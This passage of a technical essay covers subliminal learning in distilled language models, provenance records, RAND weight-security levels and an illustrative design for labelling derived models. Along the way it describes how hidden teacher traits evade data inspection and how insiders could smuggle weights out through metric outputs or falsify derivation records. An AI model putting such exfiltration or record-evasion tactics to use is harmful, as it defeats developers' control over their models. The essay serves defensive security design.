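In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a suitable step size for each adapter. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, the student chose cats 87 per cent of the time when trained with the narrowest adapter and 3 per cent of the time under full training. Full training could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full training in a small model. So the effect is not unique to adapters, but a developer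 who tests only one set-up could miss it.

### Inspecting data or recording its origin

These experiments show that an inspector who reads training data, or filters it for forbidden subjects, can miss what a student model will learn from it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think the signal comes largely from accidental connections in the teacher's weights. When they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. If they are right, the numbers in the training data may contain no meaning for an inspector to find.

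More specialised inspection may still work. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer of animal preferences without harming the student's performance on its task. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) found that a model could detect such signals from the probability it assigned to the text, even when a model from another family had written it. But that test compares specific explanations for the text, such as a secret harmful instruction and no instruction, so the inspector has to know what to look for.

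A developer can use a record of origin without recognising the trait. If the record links a file of numbers to the model that generated it, the developer can examine that model directly and find every student trained on the file. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the source model may work where content filters fail. Under the join rule, the file keeps the teacher's label even if it contains only digits, and passing a content check is not a good enough reason to weaken that label.

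The record also has to include the teacher's prompt. In the owl experiment, the biased teacher and the unbiased original had identical weights and differed only in their prompts, so a record that gave only the model's name would not show which of them generated a given set of numbers.

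## Restricting weights, checkpoints and distilled models inside a developer

A developer that distils its own models runs the teacher, stores its answers and trains the student, so it can record each step as it happens, including the teacher's prompt, instead of looking for traces afterwards. It also controls the storage, so it could block access to a file based on the file's origin. Published systems already do much of the recording, but they mostly use the records to explain or verify a model's history rather than to restrict access.

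### What developers already record

NVIDIA keeps a derivation graph for the training of its Nemotron models. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* describes three training stages, which use three datasets and produce three models:

```
pretrained model    -->  pretraining text
instruction model   -->  pretrained model, instruction examples
final model         -->  instruction model, reinforcement learning prompts
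```

Weights & Biases, a commercial service for tracking experiments, stores the graph. An engineer can select the final model and follow the arrows back to the original data, for example to find the stage that introduced a fault.

The graph depends on what engineers and their code declare. An engineer who adds a new type of object has to write a short function that lists its inputs. In NVIDIA's examples, the command for importing an outside checkpoint takes a file location and a step number but no parent, so an imported model can enter the graph without ancestors. Large files can stay in shared storage, with only their location in the graph, and the permissions on that storage then determine who can read the weights. NVIDIA doesn't describe signing the records or using them to check access.

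Experiment trackers typically hold unauthenticated records, according to Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, so an outsider has little reason to trust them. Their system, built at Intel, produces attestations, which are signed statements of the inputs and process behind a file:

1. Before a training job uses a file, Atlas calculates the file's hash and compares it with a list of expected values.
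2. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that isolates a program and can prove which code is running.
3. When the job ends, Atlas signs a record of the inputs, operations and outputs with a key generated inside that environment.
4. The record includes the hash of each input's own attestation, so changing an early record breaks its link to every later one.
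5. A log that accepts additions but no changes stores the attestations.

The next job can check this whole chain before it accepts a model. The check can keep an altered file out of training, but it doesn't determine which employees may read the file. Atlas handles confidentiality separately, through encryption and isolation.

Signing and checking added less than 8 per cent to training time in preliminary tests on small models. That seems acceptable, but the largest models train on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that hardware support for attesting GPUs was still incomplete. They also leave out attacks that copy a model using its answers.

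C2PA, a coalition best known for signed records of where photographs and videos came from, has extended its format to models. Under its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the record for a fine-tuned model or an adapter lists the base model and training data as ingredients, and the record for a checkpoint lists the previous checkpoint and the data. The record for an answer can include the model and the prompt, which would distinguish the teacher prompted to love owls from the same model without the prompt. C2PA has no guidance yet for ensembles, in which several models produce an output together.

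A C2PA record can also state that nobody may train on a model or its outputs. This is close to the label that would forbid distillation, but the record only states the restriction and does not enforce it. The format is meant to reveal tampering. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes an earlier Microsoft system with the same purpose.

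The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project has a narrower aim. Spoczynski and colleagues describe it as a way to sign model files and say it would need additional tools to track a model's full ancestry.

| System | What it records | Who signs | What the record decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's pipeline | datasets and models at each stage | no signature described | nothing; engineers consult it |
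| Atlas | hashes, operations and earlier attestations | a key inside the protected environment | whether a job accepts an input |
| C2PA | ingredients, and optional terms for training | usually the model's provider | nothing by itself; users can verify it |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | the identity of the model files | the publisher | nothing by itself; users can verify it |

### RAND's security levels

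The most detailed public guidance on keeping weights from being stolen comes from RAND (2024), a policy research organisation that interviewed about 30 security and AI experts. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of rules for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | log every access |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | keep weights on servers; prevent or search for copies that break the rules |
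| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | keep a few central copies; let staff use them only through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | leading state-backed groups | use separate machines with hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | the most capable states, on their highest priorities | isolate the network completely, or use devices that can't output the weights |

Each level includes the rules of the levels below it. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

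The rules are clearest about full copies. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each one. Researchers can still fine-tune a model through an interface that accepts inputs and returns results and gradients without exposing the weights. RAND considers quantisation mainly as a way to steal a model. A thief may need only four bits of each weight, so a developer should base its output limits on that smaller size. RAND treats distillation as an attack by customers, and at SL3 the developer monitors queries and blocks those that look like distillation attempts.

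RAND's tables of measures have no rule for choosing the security level of a model made from a protected one. They don't specify whether a developer's own distilled student needs the same level as its teacher, or who could approve a lower one. At SL4, they require a record of how software was built, but not of which model came from which. RAND does suggest that a developer could match protection to each model's assessed risk. It also suggests that the developer could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them, which would suit derived models well.

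*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, extends the levels to the techniques used to build models. These are harder to contain than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. According to the study, weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a developer may need to protect a weak model that contains a valuable new method.

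There is less public information about what developers do. In 2024, RAND found that their voluntary safety frameworks did not yet include concrete security plans. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, but noted that none had said so publicly. According to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is developing SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. These accounts don't show whether any developer automatically gives a student model its teacher's security level.

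### A design for one restricted model

The following design is an illustration, not a description of any company's system. It combines the derivation graph with encrypted storage. A developer has a base model with a trillion parameters and labels it as follows:

```
may start jobs that use it:     20 people on the weights team
may make other models from it:  only runs that the model's owner approves
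may leave the cluster:          no
```

The second line separates reading a model's outputs from training on them. A customer-support analyst may need to read the model's answers, but that shouldn't let the analyst train a student model on them.

Staff make six things from the base model:

```
checkpoint         -->  base model, new training text
quantised copy     -->  base model
adapter            -->  base model, legal documents
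merged model       -->  base model, coding model
logged outputs     -->  base model, customers' prompts
distilled student  -->  logged outputs, public 8-billion-parameter model
```

The storage system encrypts every file. A separate key service gives a job the key only after this check:

```
find the signed record that matches the file's hash
if there is none, refuse
trace the file back through all its ancestors
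combine their current labels, applying any approved declassification
if the label allows this person, this purpose and this destination,
    give the job the key
otherwise refuse and log the request
```

When a job writes a new file, the job launcher signs a record of the inputs, the code and the output. Engineers can start jobs but don't hold the signing key. A job may use a model for hours, so the time it takes to search the graph matters little.

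| Object | Default label | Process that writes the record | Check at read or export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | base's, joined with the new text's | training job | weights team only; no export |
| Quantised copy | base's | conversion job | the same as for the base |
| Adapter | base's, joined with the legal documents' | fine-tuning job | user needs permission for the base as well |
| Merged model | join of both parents' labels | merging job | user must have permission for both parents |
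| Logged outputs | prompts' label for reading; base's for training and export | answering service | reading, training and export need separate permissions |
| Distilled student | base's, joined with the prompts' | training job | the same as for the base until someone approves a weaker label |

Letting support staff read the logs is already a declassification, since the answers in them came from a model the staff can't open. The developer approves this in advance for all answers, because customers have seen them anyway, but keeps the restriction on training.

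For each answer, the answering service also records the model version and any hidden instructions that the developer added to the prompt.

### Approving a weaker label

For each object, the base model's owner and a security reviewer must both agree to a weaker label, and neither may have made the object. Some objects need further consent:

| Object | Who else must agree | Evidence for a weaker label |
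|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | owner of the new text | the reason for restricting the base no longer applies |
| Quantised copy | nobody | the same, since the copy behaves much like the base |
| Adapter | owner of the legal documents | tests for leaked text, and a review of what the file reveals about the base |
| Merged model | owner of the coding model | the reasons for restricting both parents no longer apply |
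| Logged outputs | whoever is responsible for customers' data | for reading, removal of private details; for training, a named student and purpose |
| Distilled student | whoever is responsible for customers' data | tests of its abilities, safety and memory of private text, plus the teacher's record |

The dimensions of the adapter's tables reveal the dimensions of the base model. A developer may not mind, particularly if it has already published them. If the base model's design is secret, the reviewer should consider what the adapter reveals before letting it leave.

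A teacher model's logged outputs need the narrowest approvals, because student models trained on them can learn traits that no reviewer would notice in the outputs. Each approval should cover one named student, not every future training run, so that the developer can immediately identify the affected students if it later finds a fault in the teacher.

### Revoking the base

Suppose the developer discovers that it trained the base model on data it had no right to use. It withdraws the base, and the key service searches forward through the graph:

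| Object | Effect of revoking the base |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and quantised copy | no new job can load them |
| Adapter | no new job can load it, and an exported copy has no base to run on inside the developer |
| Merged model | no new job can load it, even though the coding model remains available |
| Logged outputs | investigators can read them, but nobody can train on them |
| Distilled student | no new internal job can load it; released copies keep working |

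The service must also stop jobs that are already running, because they have the weights in memory. Sandhu and Suri's design for documents needed a second command for the same reason.

How far a revocation should spread depends on the reason for it. An order to delete everything made from unlawful data would apply even to a student model that had received a weaker label. If an engineer has only moved to another team, the developer should remove the engineer's access and leave approved student models alone. The developer needs to record the reason for each declassification so that it can tell which approvals a revocation should cancel.

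The key service cannot control copies on customers' own machines, but a lock inside the model might help. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, remove a small set of influential weights and use their positions and values as a key. Without the key, one of their image classifiers scored 1.02 per cent on a test with 100 categories, about the same as guessing. Later updates change only the weights in the key, so the developer can send authorised users a small new key instead of a whole model.

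The developer could refuse to send a former customer the next key, but the customer could keep using the old one. Wang and colleagues tested the lock on image models and small language models, so its effect on a trillion-parameter chatbot is uncertain. A student model trained on the unlocked model's answers wouldn't have the lock.

### Export limits and file sizes

A thief inside the developer might ignore the export check and try to smuggle out weights through permitted channels, such as test results. A limit on total output makes this slower, but its value depends heavily on the size of the file:

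- The base model's trillion parameters take up 2 TB at two bytes each.
- The quantised copy takes up 0.5 TB at four bits each.
- The 8-billion-parameter student takes up 16 GB at two bytes each, or about 4 GB at four bits.

RAND gives several examples of limits. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights might take out less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, all connections together might carry up to 5 per cent. At SL5, an isolated network may release no more than 50 GB a month, and several people must review whatever leaves. Applied to the base model, these limits would allow the following:

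| Limit on output | Time to remove the 4-bit base | Time to remove the student | Time to remove a 4-bit student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 2 TB a year (20 GB) | 25 years | 10 months | 2 months |
| 5% of 0.5 TB a year (25 GB) | 20 years | 8 months | 2 months |
| 50 GB a month | 10 months | 10 days | 2 days |

A limit that protects the base model for decades may protect the student for less than a year. RAND recommends a large safety margin, such as treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. With 4-bit base weights and that margin, a limit of 1 per cent a year would be 0.5 GB, and removing even the 4-bit student would take about eight years. The margin therefore greatly improves the student's protection, although RAND proposed it because a thief might need only part of a model.

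RAND also suggests, as an example, a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts, which would undo much of this protection. If all 50 researchers used their full quotas, they could remove 600 GB in a year, more than the size of the 4-bit base. One researcher alone could take the 4-bit student in four months.

Basing the limit on the smallest restricted model would be safer but hard to work with. One per cent of a 4 GB model is 40 MB a year, which a researcher could use up with a few hundred charts. RAND concedes that output limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

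The derivation record avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on size. The export service would refuse a 4 GB file derived from the base model but allow a 4 GB file of public text. But a thief could hide the student's weights in something that looks like test results, so the developer still needs the output limit. The developer should also store restricted students where staff can't read their weights directly.

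### Label creep in research

Applied literally, the join rule would make research very difficult. If a researcher measures the base model's error on a test, the result is derived from the base model, so it gets the same label. She couldn't show a chart of the result to a colleague outside the weights team, and a paper that included the chart would be restricted too.

The developer can prevent most of this by approving routine outputs in advance. A million error measurements at four bytes each take up 4 MB, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 4-bit base. A standing approval could release such figures under a label that lets the whole company read them.

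The approval must cover a fixed formula for calculating the error. RAND warns that an engineer who can choose the formula could use the results to extract the weights. For example, the engineer could define the "error" as the value of one weight, then repeat the calculation for the next.

This works less well for open-ended research. Someone studying how the model represents ideas may need to inspect millions of internal values without knowing in advance which will matter. RAND notes that popular software for this work needs full access to the weights and so doesn't meet SL3. RAND's alternative is an isolated room where researchers can run anything but can't take devices in or out. The research could continue there, though more slowly and with fewer people.

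RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits, with some expecting little effect on legitimate work and others expecting severe harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting techniques to conflict even more with productivity, because the highest levels of protection can restrict researchers' travel and communication. Label creep is therefore a good reason to reserve the strictest labels for a few models, but a weaker reason to leave derived models unlabeled, since most of the delay comes from treating every chart as if it were a copy of the weights.

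### Jobs that leave no record

Engineers often write quick scripts outside the official pipeline. If a script quantises the base model and saves the result without recording a parent, a graph like NVIDIA's may not link the two. Asking engineers to be more careful would help only a little.

Encrypted storage gives engineers a practical reason to use the launcher, because a script started any other way can't get the key to the base model. The launcher unlocks the files itself, so the script doesn't need to declare them. The launcher then gives everything the script writes the combined label of all the files unlocked for that job. This is ADEPT-50's high-water mark applied to a single job. If the label is too strict for a harmless file, the engineer can split the job in two or ask for a weaker label.

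The developer would have to search for files that existed before the tracking system. RAND already expects a similar search at SL2 if the developer doesn't prevent copies from being made. The developer could quarantine any weight file that has no record and compare the file's fingerprint with those of its own models to find a likely parent. A false match would take up some of an engineer's time but wouldn't lead to a public accusation.

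Once a job has loaded the weights, it must also be unable to send them elsewhere. This requires restricted network connections and, at SL4, confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a trusted execution environment. In mid-2024, RAND described the technology for GPUs as not yet ready for production. It has advanced since then. Wang and colleagues report that Google's Private AI Compute runs models such as Gemini in protected environments on Google's own chips. This protects a model while it runs, but doesn't show that a developer can track a whole training run the same way.

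### Insiders who write the records

An engineer who maintains the launcher could change it to omit the arrow from a student to its teacher. The false record would still have a valid signature, and the student would look like an ordinary model trained on public text.

The developer can make this harder by dividing the work. Under RAND's SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds a delay of perhaps 24 hours, which gives others time to notice a malicious change. It also adds logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing. A trusted execution environment can also withhold its signature if someone has altered the launcher.

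Keeping separate records in different systems would also help. The answering service logs which job requested a million answers, and the storage system logs which job later read them. If the student model's record doesn't list those answers, comparing it with the two logs would reveal the omission. To hide the omission, an insider would have to falsify all three records or find an accomplice on each team.

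These measures help a developer guard against individual employees, but they give outsiders much less protection because senior managers could order every team to leave the same derivation out of its records. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that whoever runs the log is honest, so a regulator or customer who doubts the developer would want an independent organisation to run it. The log could contain hashes instead of models, which would limit what the developer had to reveal. The independent organisation could then detect later changes to the log, but not a training run that the developer never recorded.

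### Students that need no restriction

Many distilled models are harmless. A small model that sorts complaints by subject doesn't become dangerous because a restricted model labelled its training examples. If every such model had to stay on the weights team's machines, the developer would lose much of the benefit of making small, cheap models.

The default label should therefore be temporary, and reviewers should be able to replace it quickly with a weaker one. They could compare the student with public models of similar size. If the student has no dangerous ability that those models lack, restricting its weights does little for safety, since anybody can already download an equivalent. The developer may still want to keep it private for commercial reasons, but that requires ordinary business security, not SL4.

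Small size alone is a poor reason to skip the review. A small student can result from a long and expensive process, and it is the easiest model to steal. Ability tests can also miss traits it picked up from its teacher. Reviewers can accept that risk quickly for a complaint sorter that outputs only one of ten categories, because it has little opportunity to act on a hidden trait. If a student writes code or controls other software, reviewers should look more closely at its teacher, even if the student passes the same tests.
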